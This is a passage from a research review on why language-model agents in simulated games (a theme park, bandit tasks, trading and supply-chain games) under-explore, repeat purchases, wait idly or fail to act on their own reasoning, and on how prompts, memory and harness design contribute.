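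Agents are partly sensible to prefer rides, because a park without rides gets no guests. Their preference for coasters is harder to defend early in the game, because in the two cheapest tiers the coaster costs the most of the three rides and carries the fewest people.

Guests also notice a lack of variety. When GPT-5 surveyed guests during its practice session, many had left because of "too few unique attractions". In Grok 4's practice notes, 22 of 25 guests had similar complaints, though that park had only one ride.

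### From cheap rides to crowded parks

GPT-5 usually started well, quickly building cheap rides, mostly in good spots, and earning enough to pay for research. It then tended to research the blue roller coaster first, which was the most expensive blue item at $18,000, and lost time before it could build one (16 turns in one game).

After its research, GPT-5 usually built only blue coasters. Its parks drew large crowds, but GPT-5 still had only yellow janitors and mechanics to maintain them.

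The manual's figures suggest how quickly repairs pile up. Each breakdown of a blue coaster costs 4.5% of its price, or $810, to repair. In Grok 4's practice notes, a yellow mechanic got through about $1,000 of repairs a day, so one broken coaster would keep that mechanic busy for most of a day. Suppose a park has ten blue coasters, each runs 15 times a day, and the listed breakdown rate of 2% applies to every run. The park can then expect

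10 × 15 × 0.02 = 3 breakdowns a day,

or $2,430 of repairs, more than two yellow mechanics can handle. A busy park would probably run its coasters more often than that.

Dirt also built up, causing the day-to-day swings in attendance, but GPT-5 kept adding coasters.

Too many blue coasters can also make a park too intense. The manual recommends an average ride intensity of about 5. A blue coaster has an intensity of 7 and a blue carousel has 3, so a park with equal numbers of each would average 5. Yellow coasters are easier to justify because their intensity is 4, compared with 1 for a yellow carousel and 2 for a yellow Ferris wheel. A park full of yellow coasters is therefore closer to the target than one with an even mix of yellow rides.

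### Growth mattered more than variety

GPT-5 still scored higher than any other language model. In medium mode, it scored about four times as high as Sonnet 4.5, which came second. GPT-5's fast, repetitive building therefore did better than Sonnet's timid play, but this doesn't show that repetition itself helped, because GPT-5 also placed its rides better and hardly ever waited.

During practice, Sonnet wrote notes on the value of variety. In one, it attributed a park's steady profit of $1,088 a day to four different rides, well-managed stock and a mechanic. In another, it wrote that adding a third yellow carousel cut the number of guests from 102 to 87 and profit from $1,681 to $888, and concluded that diversity matters more than capacity. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues doubt that the carousel caused the drop, because a new ride can initially only raise the park's rating. They consider dirt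 a more likely cause.

Grok 4 drew a similar lesson from even worse evidence. It noted that selling a duplicate coaster turned a daily loss of $18,880 into a profit of $6,966. The park's capacity fell by 12, which matches the capacity of a blue coaster, a ride that costs $18,000 and sells for $11,880. If Grok 4 had bought the ride the day before, as Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suspect, the purchase and the sale explain the whole improvement. In that case, excluding both transactions, the park's loss grew from $880 the day before the sale to $4,914 on the day of the sale.

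More variety might have helped GPT-5. With practice notes, it researched blue Ferris wheels in half of its medium-mode games, and its average score rose from 4.44% to 6.52% of the human ceiling. But the gain could also have come from the better staff it sometimes researched in those games, or from chance, because the scores varied so much.

In other games, agents that choose more varied activities don't always perform better. *Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2025) measured how varied agents' activities were in an online game's economy. Agents using ReAct, the same loop as in the theme park, chose a narrower range of activities than the study's own agent and performed worse. Agents that acted at random or followed fixed rules chose a wide range but also performed worse. An agent seems to need both variety and some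 idea of which activities are worthwhile.

### When an option's name suggests its value

A model may favour roller coasters because of what it learned about the words in training. An expectation that comes from an option's name, and not from its results in the task, is called a semantic prior. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested how strongly such expectations affect choices. (Suleman, of Skyfall AI, is also an author of the theme-park study.)

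In the main tests, an agent chose among three options on each of ten turns. One option always gave a reward of 75, one 50 and one 25, so trying each once was enough to find the best. The prompt showed how often the agent had chosen each option and the average reward it had received from that option. Some prompts described a plain bandit problem, some a farmer choosing a field to plant, and some a website recommending clothes to a user in a known climate.

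The options had one of four kinds of name. These are examples from the farming task:

| Kind of name | Pays 75 | Pays 50 | Pays 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Highest | Intermediate | Lowest |
| General knowledge | Productive Grassland | Rocky Hills | Arid Desert |
| Praise or criticism | Phenomenal | Typical | Repulsive |
| Random code | f4tjo5 | 88pdak | 4y11s9 |

The first three kinds also had a misleading version in which the best and worst options swapped names, so "Arid Desert" yielded 75 and "Productive Grassland" yielded 25.

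Austin and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, with ten runs per condition. Informative names sharply reduced Qwen's exploration. In the plain bandit problem, it tried all three options in every run when they were named with random codes, but only one option per run when the names accurately gave their rank.

The next table gives the regret in the clothing task as a share of the largest possible loss. An agent that always picks the best option scores 0, and one that always picks the worst scores 1. UCB1, a standard rule that ignores names, scores 0.15 because it tries each of the two worse options once, losing 25 + 50 = 75 out of a possible 500.

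| Names | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank, helpful | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Rank, misleading | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| General knowledge, helpful | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| General knowledge, misleading | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Praise or criticism, helpful | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Praise or criticism, misleading | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Random code | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

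Trusting a name could lower an agent's regret by at most 0.15 compared with UCB1, but could raise it by up to 0.85. The rank names are the least realistic test, since calling an option "Highest" is almost an instruction to choose it. General-knowledge names are closer to "roller coaster". Their effect varied by task, and misleading ones gave Qwen a regret of 0.86 with clothes but only 0.28 with fields.

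Names don't fully explain OLMo's narrow choices, because it tried only 1.2 clothing options on average even when the options were labelled with random codes. Its regret of 0.47 is close to the 0.50 an agent would average by picking one option at random and never changing. OLMo apparently tended to stick with its first choice whatever the options were called, and informative names mainly affected which option it chose first.

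Gemini usually tried every option, except when the options were actual clothes. In one run, the user was looking for a shirt in a cold climate. The reward was 75 for a tank top, 50 for a midweight T-shirt and 25 for a flannel shirt. Gemini never tried the tank top because it reasoned that it was the worst choice for cold weather. After two low rewards, it went back to the flannel shirt because it thought flannel suited the climate better.

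Misleading names harmed Gemini more in the plain bandit problem when the list of options was longer. With misleading rank names, its regret rose from 0.27 with three options to 0.60 with five, and it tried fewer than three of the five on average. The theme park has 36 items, so a model that explores a short list well might still neglect many of them.

### Negative rewards and exploration

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every payout, so the options paid −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the options stayed the same, but the models explored far more. In the clothing task with misleading rank names, Qwen's regret fell from 0.90 to 0.15 and OLMo's from 1.00 to 0.38.

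A second experiment forced the agent's first choice and varied its payout from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to try something else when the payout was below zero. Gemini showed this effect only with the names of clothes. The size of the payout had no consistent effect, so the models seem to have treated a minus sign as a signal that something was wrong.

This could help explain repeated purchases in the theme park, though nobody has tested it there. A mediocre coaster usually earns more than it costs to run, so the agent sees no loss that might prompt it to try another ride.

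A prompt can reduce the influence of names on an agent's choices. With misleading rank names in the clothing task, OLMo tried only one option per run. When the prompt warned that names might mislead and told the agent to explore, OLMo tried 2.9 options on average, and its regret fell from 1.00 to 0.25. When the names were accurate, the same instructions raised its regret from 0.00 to 0.16 because exploring was wasteful.

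### Overpriced ships

In SidConArena, a trading game that Feng, Chen and He (2026) adapted from the board game *Sidereal Confluence*, agents also seem to overvalue an item because of what it suggests. Players trade resources, turn them into other resources, and use a resource called Ships to bid for colonies and technologies in sealed auctions. The game gives each agent a table of values, in which a Ship is worth about one unit.

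Agents sometimes offered or asked for much more than a Ship was worth. GPT-4o mini gave three units of Industry, worth 3, for one Ship and judged the deal highly favourable. Claude Opus 4 offered two units of Food, worth 2, for one Ship and called this a fair trade. Qwen-Plus asked for goods worth 5.5 in exchange for one Ship, right after being told in its prompt that a Ship was worth about 1.

Feng and colleagues attribute the repeated purchases to a mixture of semantic priors and the Ships' real importance in auctions. That importance could justify some of the high prices. The highest bidder chooses first, so one extra Ship can decide who gets the best colony. If that colony is worth four units more than the next best, a player who needs one more Ship to win should be willing to pay up to four units for the Ship. To show that a price was wrong, a researcher would have to know what the player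 could have won with the Ship.

Qwen-Plus's request is weaker evidence than GPT-4o mini's purchase, because a seller who asks a high price may be bargaining. In another trade, DeepSeek V3.2 sold one Ship for two units of Culture, worth 2, and called this excellent value. DeepSeek was right by the game's own table, and the buyer overpaid, but Feng and colleagues count it as an error. They present the trades as illustrations and don't estimate how often agents overvalue Ships.

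Agents can overpay for reasons unrelated to an item's name. In the auction game Cattle Trade, Müller and Müller found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite paid 1,193 coins for each set of four animals, while the best players paid 600 to 750. It had a habit of raising its own bid, which would drive up prices whatever the animals were called.

### Why roller coasters?

Models from several companies preferred coasters, so a semantic prior is a plausible explanation. But the models also shared a manual in which coasters are described as "high-value" rides and the only worked example of research shows how to unlock the red roller coaster as quickly as possible. The models may have been following that example rather than an association from training.

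The manual might also weaken the effect of names, since it gives every ride's price, capacity and running cost. *Show-Harness* (2026) tested a similar question with Gemini 3.1 Pro controlling a robot. When each movement command came with a written explanation, arbitrary symbols worked nearly as well as meaningful names. Without explanations, meaningful names were still usable, but the robot succeeded in only one of 20 attempts with arbitrary symbols. However, this experiment tested whether the model understood commands, not which options it preferred, and the agents in SidConArena overpaid for Ships despite having a table of values.

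Coasters also bring in a lot of money per rider, and the game state shows each ride's revenue every day. The figures below use the manual's highest ticket prices and subtract the cost of a run but not repairs.

| Ride | Profit per run, four riders | Profit per run, full | Full-run profit per $1,000 of building cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow carousel | $15 | $23 | $92 |
| Yellow Ferris wheel | $10 | $40 | $67 |
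| Yellow roller coaster | $32 | $32 | $32 |
| Blue carousel | $22 | $82 | $55 |
| Blue Ferris wheel | $8 | $120 | $16 |
| Blue roller coaster | $55 | $215 | $12 |

With four riders, the coaster earns the most in both tiers, so an agent that looks only at each ride's daily revenue would easily conclude that coasters are best. But a new coaster's revenue doesn't show how much the park gained, because some of its riders may have come from existing coasters. It also leaves out the extra guests that a ride with more seats could attract.

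By the same figures, researching the blue coaster first looks like a mistake for a small park, but building several in a rich one could be sensible. Early in the game, cash is scarce, and carousels return far more per dollar. Later, a rich park is limited mainly by its one action a day, and a full blue coaster earns more for that action than any other yellow or blue ride, even after about $16 a run for expected repairs. The manual doesn't give the size of the penalty for duplicates, so it can't be used to calculate when another coaster stops being worthwhile.

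An agent may also copy its own past purchases. If its memory covers only the last five turns and it built a coaster on each of them, the memory contains no example of building anything else. This could help explain why the agent keeps building coasters, but not why it chose them in the first place. Two related tendencies, greediness (settling on the best option tried so far) and frequency bias (repeating the most common action in the prompt), could have the same effect.

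Renaming the rides would help decide between these explanations, but a literature search found no study that has done so. The closest experiments change the names of commands or tasks. For example, *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) replaced commands such as "take" with synonyms ("grab") or meaningless codes ("z2"). This can show whether an agent depends on familiar wording, but not whether an item's name makes the agent more likely to buy it.

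In a theme-park game, researchers could swap the names "carousel" and "roller coaster" throughout the game and its manual but leave each ride's figures and description unchanged. An agent that still preferred whatever was called a roller coaster would be responding to the name, while one that switched to the ride now called a carousel would be responding to the ride's figures or the manual's description. To test separately whether the agent copies its earlier purchases, researchers could start it in the same park several times and change only the purchases in its recent history.

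## Why do agents repeat familiar actions even when they know better?

A theme-park agent that keeps buying roller coasters may have decided too early that they are the best ride, or it may be copying its own recent purchases. These two causes are hard to tell apart in the park, so researchers study them in button-pressing games called multi-armed bandits, where they call each option an arm.

In a bandit, the player's actions don't change the options. The best button on turn 1 is still the best on turn 50, and trying a button uses up only one turn. The player only has to decide how long to keep trying alternatives before settling on a favourite.

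### A good rule for bandits

A greedy player settles too soon. Suppose there are five buttons that pay either $1 or nothing. The best pays out 60% of the time and the others 40%. A greedy player presses each button once and from then on always presses the one with the highest average. If the best button pays nothing on its first press and any other button pays out, the player never returns to the best one, because its average stays at zero and the other's stays above zero. The chance of this is

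0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.35,

so a greedy player loses the best button immediately in about a third of games.

The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, avoids this trap by adding a bonus to the average of any button that the player has rarely pressed:

score = average reward + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the number of turns so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. On each turn, the player presses the button with the highest score. An untried button has an infinite score, so the player tries every button once. After that, a button's bonus shrinks when the player presses it and slowly grows when the player leaves it alone, so the player eventually retries even a button with poor results.

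A simpler bonus, √(1 ÷ n), where n is the number of presses, shows the effect. Suppose one button has averaged 0.70 over 16 presses and another has averaged 0.50 over four. Their scores are 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.95 and 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00. A greedy player would press the first button, but UCB selects the second because four presses are weak evidence that it is worse.

With UCB, regret (the reward lost by not always pressing the best button) grows only with the logarithm of the number of turns. Each tenfold increase in the length of a long game therefore adds roughly the same amount of regret. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) cites a proof that no rule can make regret grow more slowly in the long run. Researchers therefore compare language models with UCB.

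### Early tests with GPT-4

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the five-button game described above. They tried dozens of set-ups, some with a hint to explore or a request for written reasoning, and all but one failed. Usually the model stopped pressing the best button after the early turns. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 did this in more than 60% of 500-turn games. A few set-ups failed because the model instead pressed all the buttons about equally often until the end.

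The exception was GPT-4 when it had a hint to explore and a running summary of each button's results, and wrote out its reasoning. It went the whole second half without pressing the best button in only 3% of its 200-turn games. With a raw list of past results instead of the summary, this happened in 12% of games.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that greediness only partly explains these failures. In games of 100 turns, GPT-4 with the basic prompt abandoned the best button about as often as a greedy rule did (50% against 48%). But a greedy rule always presses the button with the highest average so far, and GPT-4 did so on only 52% of turns. It often stayed with one button for several turns, and that button can't always have had the highest average.

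Later models show this persistence more clearly. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between two planets, X and Y, 100 times per game. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time and the models always gave their most likely answer, they chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games. After a turn without a reward, they switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time.

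This persistence didn't reduce their rewards, because the planets were equally good. When planet X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models chose X on at least 95% of turns and did almost as well as possible. But they nearly always started with X anyway, and Wang and colleagues never made Y the better planet, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the models would have abandoned a bad first choice.

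*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) suggests that language-model agents often don't explore their choice of partners. In its experiment, a model had 50 rounds in which to delegate work to either of two partner agents. Models usually committed to one partner within the first few rounds, and in many runs they stayed with the worse one until the end.

### Greediness in small models

The most detailed study of these habits is by Schmied and colleagues, from April 2025. They tested Google's open Gemma 2 models with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The prompt described a room of coloured buttons and listed the model's recent presses and rewards. Each button's reward varied randomly around a fixed average between 0 and 1. The models played 64 games of 50 turns each.

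The table shows the share of ten buttons that each model pressed at least once.

| Model | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 40% | about 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65% | about 25% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 65% | about 25% |

The models tried almost no new buttons after about ten turns, although 40 turns remained. They gave very high probabilities to buttons that had already produced high rewards. With 20 buttons available, the larger models tried only 45% of them.

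The result depended partly on the labels. When the options had numbers instead of colours, the 27B model tried almost 90% of the options when there were ten and 60% when there were twenty. Working through numbers in order may be easier than keeping track of colours. The share of options an agent tries in one game is therefore a poor guide to the share it will try in a game with differently named options.

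Low coverage also reduces reward less than one might expect. If the buttons' averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten has an average of about 0.91, the best of six or seven about 0.87, and the best of four 0.80. If the untried buttons are no better than the tried ones, the 27B model lost only about 0.04 per turn by leaving three or four untried. It could lose much more by misjudging the buttons it had tried.

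Greediness can even help in short games with many options. With 20 buttons and 50 turns, the 9B and 27B models had lower regret than UCB, which must use its first 20 turns to try each button once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the game's length, which they consider too short for 20 buttons. Similarly, a good player wouldn't buy each of the 36 items once in a medium-mode theme park, because that would use up 36 of the 100 days.

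### Copying the most common action

A model may also repeat an action just because the action appears many times in its prompt. Schmied and colleagues call this frequency bias and measured it with artificial histories. They let a random player make between two and ten button presses, then copied the last press into the history up to 100 more times. They showed this history to the model and recorded how likely it was to press each button next.

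They counted a choice as greedy if it was the button with the best reward so far, and as frequent if it was the repeated button. When the same button was both, they counted it as greedy, so every choice counted as frequent was a bad one that ignored a better button in the history.

Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, chose the repeated button 96% of the time, and 70% of the time even with at most ten repetitions. The 27B model chose it only 14% of the time and became less certain of its choice as the repetitions increased. The larger model copied much less, but most of its choices were still greedy.

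These figures come from about 25 starting histories per model, so the large difference between the models is more reliable than the exact rates. Schmied and colleagues suspect that frequency bias comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue existing text. Text that has repeated a line 50 times will probably repeat it again. The study also trained the smaller models to explore more, which is more relevant to remedies than to causes.

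### Knowing the rule and not following it

A greedy model might not know a better strategy. To test this, Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB rule, calculate each button's score and act on the result. They gave it up to 2,048 tokens per turn, eight times the usual limit. They counted its reasoning as correct if it identified the button with the highest UCB score, so small arithmetic errors didn't matter.

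The model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time. In those cases, the model chose the button it had just identified as best only 21% of the time and made a greedy choice 58% of the time. The knowing-doing gap is this mismatch between the action an agent's own reasoning identifies as best and the action it takes.

The paper isn't consistent about these numbers. Its introduction gives the greedy share as 64%, and its appendix gives the share of correct reasoning as 89%. The 58% and 21% figures may be shares of all actions. If so, the model followed its correct reasoning about 24% of the time, which hardly changes the conclusion.

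A greedy choice in this test is the button with the highest UCB score among those already tried. It can differ from the best choice only while some button is still untried, because an untried button has an infinite score. The typical error was therefore to work out that an untried button should come next and then press a familiar one. A model that keeps leaving the same button untried repeats this error every turn, so the 58% may reflect a few untried buttons counted many times. Correct reasoning was also fairly easy on those turns, since the model only had to identify a button it had not yet pressed.

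Other small models may fail earlier, while reasoning about what to do. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar test with three options on Qwen2.5-7B. The model's main problem was knowing what to do, since its reasoning was correct on only 13.7% of turns. When its reasoning was correct, it acted on it 41.6% of the time.

Researchers also disagree about how to describe the gap between a model's reasoning and its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes it as a failure of execution, in which a model writes a correct procedure but can't carry it out step by step. Running the procedure as ordinary code avoids the problem. This description doesn't fit Gemma's typical error well, because the model had already finished the calculation and only had to name the winning button.

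*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) makes a better case for lack of ability. Another model read each reasoning trace and rated how strongly it expressed an intention to explore. For reasoning models, this rating had no detectable relation to how new or rare the chosen options were. But when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty, stronger intentions went with newer choices. The study therefore calls the problem an "intention-ability gap", meaning that the models intended to explore but couldn't tell which choices were exploratory.

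That explanation suits tasks with a huge number of possible choices. In a room with ten coloured buttons, the prompt makes it fairly easy to identify the untried ones, so a model that doesn't press them is more likely to be repeating familiar actions out of habit. The theme park falls between these cases, because an agent can easily tell that it has never hired a clown, but working out whether a clown is worth a day's action is much harder.

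### From belief to action

Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model has worked out. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied the numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes a prompt. They trained a linear probe, a simple weighted sum, to predict a hidden fact about the game from these numbers, and then tested it on new games. If the probe succeeds, the model contains that information in an easily readable form. The researchers call such information an internal belief.

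They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three classes of game:

- In repeated matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same time and receive points that depend on both choices. The hidden fact is how often the opponent plays each letter.
- Generalized Kuhn Poker is a simplified poker game with three players, 20 numbered cards and up to three rounds of betting. The hidden facts are the opponents' cards.
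- In The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue about a secret word that one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know. The hidden facts are the word and the chameleon's identity.

The probes usually predicted these facts better than the models did when asked directly. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder kind of probe.

To find out whether the models used this information, the team calculated which action would earn the most points in the matrix games if the model's internal belief were true. Always choosing that action would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the model counts as doing worse even if it gives the other action only a small probability. But the losses were also large. Llama 3.1 70B got only 34.4% of the way from random play to the best possible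 play, and acting on its internal belief would have gained it 96.2% of the points it was missing. The conclusion also held when the team counted only each model's most likely action.

The models' bad choices can't be fully explained by a failure to use what they knew about their opponents, which is what the phrase "belief-action gap" suggests. In one example prompt, action A earns 4.2 or 4.4 points depending on the opponent's move, while action B earns 9.6 or 7.9. B is better whatever the opponent does, so the player doesn't need to predict the opponent's move. When the payoffs are random, as they were in this test, one action is better regardless of the opponent's move in half of all games. A model that chooses badly in those games has failed to compare the payoffs or has some other reason for its choice.

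One reason was Llama's bias toward the action labeled A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the better action, but when B was better, its probability of choosing B was much lower and varied widely. It still favored A when the prompt listed B first, so the bias was toward the letter rather than its position. Writing the model's internal belief into the prompt reduced the bias but didn't consistently raise the model's score.

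The researchers also changed the models' internal beliefs directly by adding numbers to their activity, a technique called steering. In the matrix games, steering moved the models' play in the intended direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The results were close to chance in The Chameleon and with gpt-oss in poker. Beliefs therefore affect actions, but weakly. However, the probe might have found only part of the information the model uses, in which case steering would underestimate the effect.

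Newer models did better. The researchers couldn't inspect GPT-5.4 mini's internals, so they compared its actions with the beliefs it stated. Acting on those beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of trials with two actions, but in 28.1% with three. Its letter bias favoured B, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, mostly showed no letter bias.

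The three models with probes had to answer at once, whereas a theme-park agent writes a thought first. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such reasoning on gpt-oss-20b as it walked through a grid, picked up a key and unlocked a door. The study estimated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given the model's internal belief about its position. Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss fell from 0.467 when the model had to choose at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned.

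These figures are rough because the researchers estimated the value of each position from the model's own moves. Their estimates predicted only 29.2% of new moves without reasoning and 45.2% with it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Three cases are easier to interpret. In these, the model correctly identified a direction as blocked by a wall or door when asked separately, but chose that direction in the game anyway.

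Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the model explicitly announced a move in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled earlier, usually by hundreds of tokens. Some of an agent's written reasoning may therefore come after the choice it appears to explain. This matters when measuring a knowing-doing gap from written thoughts, because a thought that agrees with the action didn't necessarily lead to it.

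### Noticing problems in a longer game

Most of these experiments offer only a few simple choices. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested the gap between knowing and acting in a game closer to the theme park and the coffee market. An agent runs an electronics importer for 26 weeks and decides each week how much to order. Six kinds of hidden problem can arise, such as a congested port, a failing supplier or a sudden rise in freight prices. The agent must write down its reasons before every order, so the researchers could check whether it had noticed each problem.

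The agents' scores are based on their costs, on a scale where a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs scores 0. A score of 1 matches a program that calculates the probability of each problem using the information the agent has, plus the exact chances of problems starting and ending.

| Model | Problems noticed | Average score | Games with lower costs than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
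| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models noticed most problems, usually in the week they began, but their scores differed widely. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models' main weakness was responding to them. Each model played each scenario only once, but differences this large across 50 scenarios are unlikely to be due to luck.

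GPT-5.4 left useful options unused. In 87% of the games with a spike in freight prices, it never locked in its freight rate, although locking is free and its output mentioned the high prices. In 63% of the games with serious quality problems, it never paid $40 to inspect a delivery. It still had the best average score, so these omissions can't have lowered its score much compared with the effect of the other models' mistakes on theirs.

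Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes waited. In one game, it recognised that the port was congested, ran out of stock and still ordered nothing by sea for three weeks. It reasoned that 104 units were already on the way, but they were held up by that congestion. In another game, DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure by flying in extra goods and ordering 80 units when 117 were already in transit and customers were buying about 20 a week.

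Deb and Krishnan call all this a knowing-doing gap, but they use the term more broadly than Schmied does. In Schmied's sense, Sonnet would have to conclude that it should order more and then not do so. Sonnet recognized the congestion but concluded that ordering more would be a mistake, and it acted on that conclusion. Its error was in working out what the congestion meant for its orders.

### Which habits could explain the long games?

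Greediness could plausibly explain why agents in the theme park leave options untried and repeat purchases. An agent whose first roller coaster earns well can keep building coasters and never learn what a clown or a better shop would add. But the park differs from a bandit. The manual describes every item, so an untried item isn't a complete unknown, and trying one takes money as well as a turn. The value of an option also changes, since a tenth coaster is worth less than the first. GPT-5 may therefore have kept building coasters because it didn't notice falling returns, a mistake that wouldn't show up in a bandit with fixed payouts.

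The Gemma results also can't show how common greediness is among the theme-park agents. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and even its largest version is small by current standards. Newer models differ widely in how many options they try. In Austin and colleagues' experiments with named options, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried more than four of five fields or items of clothing on average, while Qwen3-32B tried fewer than two. A researcher would have to test GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 directly to learn whether it is greedy.

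Waiting is harder to explain. In a bandit, a greedy player repeats whatever has paid best, so greediness leads to waiting only if the agent has already waited and the result looked good. In the theme park it can look good. In the park recorded on day 5, waiting would add about $91 to the park's value by the next morning. Buying a second carousel, with its $49 of daily profit and $85 resale loss, would add only

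91 + 49 − 85 = 55 dollars

that day. An agent that compared actions by their first day's result would therefore prefer to wait. This is only a possible explanation, and GPT-5, which hardly ever waited, evidently didn't choose that way.

Frequency bias can explain waiting only once waiting is familiar. As with repeated coasters, copying could prolong a spell of waiting but not start one. It is also unclear whether the agents in these games were prone to copying at all, because the habit declined sharply between Gemma's smallest and largest versions.

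The knowing-doing gap is a poor explanation for most of the known waits. In the theme park, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 did what their written reasoning recommended, and the reasoning was wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the best candidate for a real gap, because it kept writing sensible accounts of its business while it waited in the coffee market. But a sensible account doesn't show that Haiku had decided to trade that day. To establish a gap, someone would have to count the idle days on which Haiku's reasoning named a specific trade as the best move.

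## How much is due to the prompt, the memory and the software around the model?

Some of an agent's behaviour comes from its harness, the software that determines what the model sees and how it must write its actions. In the theme park, every model had the same manual, five-turn memory and action format. A flaw in any of these could make any model wait or repeat itself.

### Formatting failures

An agent playing a theme-park game had to write each action's details as a list of Python arguments. To build a carousel, for example, it had to give the position, type, subtype, colour tier and price in the right form.

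Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble with this format when its prompt also contained notes from 100 days of practice. It began to fail repeatedly partway through six of nine games, and eventually chose waiting until the end as its best option. Gemini 2.5 Pro also began to fail repeatedly in one game, but recovered after four failed attempts.

Sonnet's decision may have been reasonable. A wait command needs no position, item or price, so it is probably the easiest command to write correctly, and an agent that can't work the controls has few other choices. But a wait rate doesn't distinguish these turns from those of an agent that has stopped trying to grow.

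The longer prompt probably triggered the formatting failures, since Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues mention them only for runs with practice notes. For the same reason, these failures are unlikely to explain why Sonnet waited so often in the main medium-mode runs. The team had checked each model's prompt for errors, but only over three turns, too few to catch a failure that starts halfway through a game.

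Some harnesses also enter waits for the model, as the Diplomacy software did after repeated invalid orders. In the November 2026 version of CoffeeBench, a model's day ends automatically if it issues no market command for 30 minutes of real time. Anyone measuring a wait rate should count these waits separately from those the model chose.

Preventing illegal moves doesn't guarantee good play. The two reinforcement-learning systems in the theme park game could choose only legal actions, but the one with full controls scored below every language model in medium mode.

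### Five turns of memory

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues limited the theme-park agents' memory to five turns because each game state is long and grows with the park. They list this as a limitation of their tests.

A short memory could help explain why Grok 4 sometimes switched research topics between payments. The recorded state from day 5 shows a profit of $91 a day. At that rate, a park needs about 22 days to earn the $2,000 for one day of slow research, and by then the previous research command has long since dropped out of the agent's memory. But the game state still lists the current research topics and counts the days of research since the last unlock, so Grok 4 had the information it needed to continue.

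Memory is a weaker explanation for Sonnet's habit of selling new attractions, because Sonnet often sold them immediately, without using the five days of results it could see.

Because the memory is short, the bad results that had discouraged Sonnet were gone from its prompt within five days of its giving up. After that, it must have kept choosing to wait because of the current state of the park, or because of its own recent waits and the thoughts that went with them. The harness may therefore have helped to prolong the waiting, though it didn't cause the original decision.

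Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues don't report tests with other memory lengths. A longer memory might not help every model, since Sonnet's formatting failures appeared when its prompt grew. In preliminary tests with more days of practice, the benefit levelled off and then reversed, which they attribute to repetitive and contradictory notes.

### Long histories and token budgets

In the coffee market, the agents may have had too much history. The June version of CoffeeBench kept an agent's full record until it passed 160,000 tokens. The model then summarised the middle and kept the instructions, the start of the run and the last 20 steps.

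Sugiura and colleagues suggest two possible causes of Claude Haiku 4.5's idle drift, in which it kept writing sensible plans but mostly waited. The growing history may have changed its behaviour, or trying not to use up its tokens may have made it too cautious.

The second idea rests on one sentence from day 26 of a run, just as the drift began, in which Haiku noted that it had used about 103,000 of 200,000 tokens, or roughly 4,000 a day. At that rate, it would have reached 200,000 around day 50, with 40 days still to play. Waiting uses few tokens, so an agent that expected to run out would have had a reason to do less. But the harness would have summarised the history around day 40 and freed up space.

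However, Haiku mentioned its token use as one of two reasons to think the simulation was heading for "successful completion", not as a problem. The sentence shows that Haiku was tracking its tokens, but not that it waited to save them.

A long history can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 made 1,269 calls to the market's functions per run, compared with Haiku's 786, and had no idle days. In the run where Haiku started drifting on day 26, its history was still well below the 160,000 tokens at which the harness summarises it, so a bad summary can't have caused the drift. In another run, the drift started on day 66. If Haiku's history grew at a similar rate in that run, the harness had already summarised it, so the drift doesn't seem to start at a particular length.

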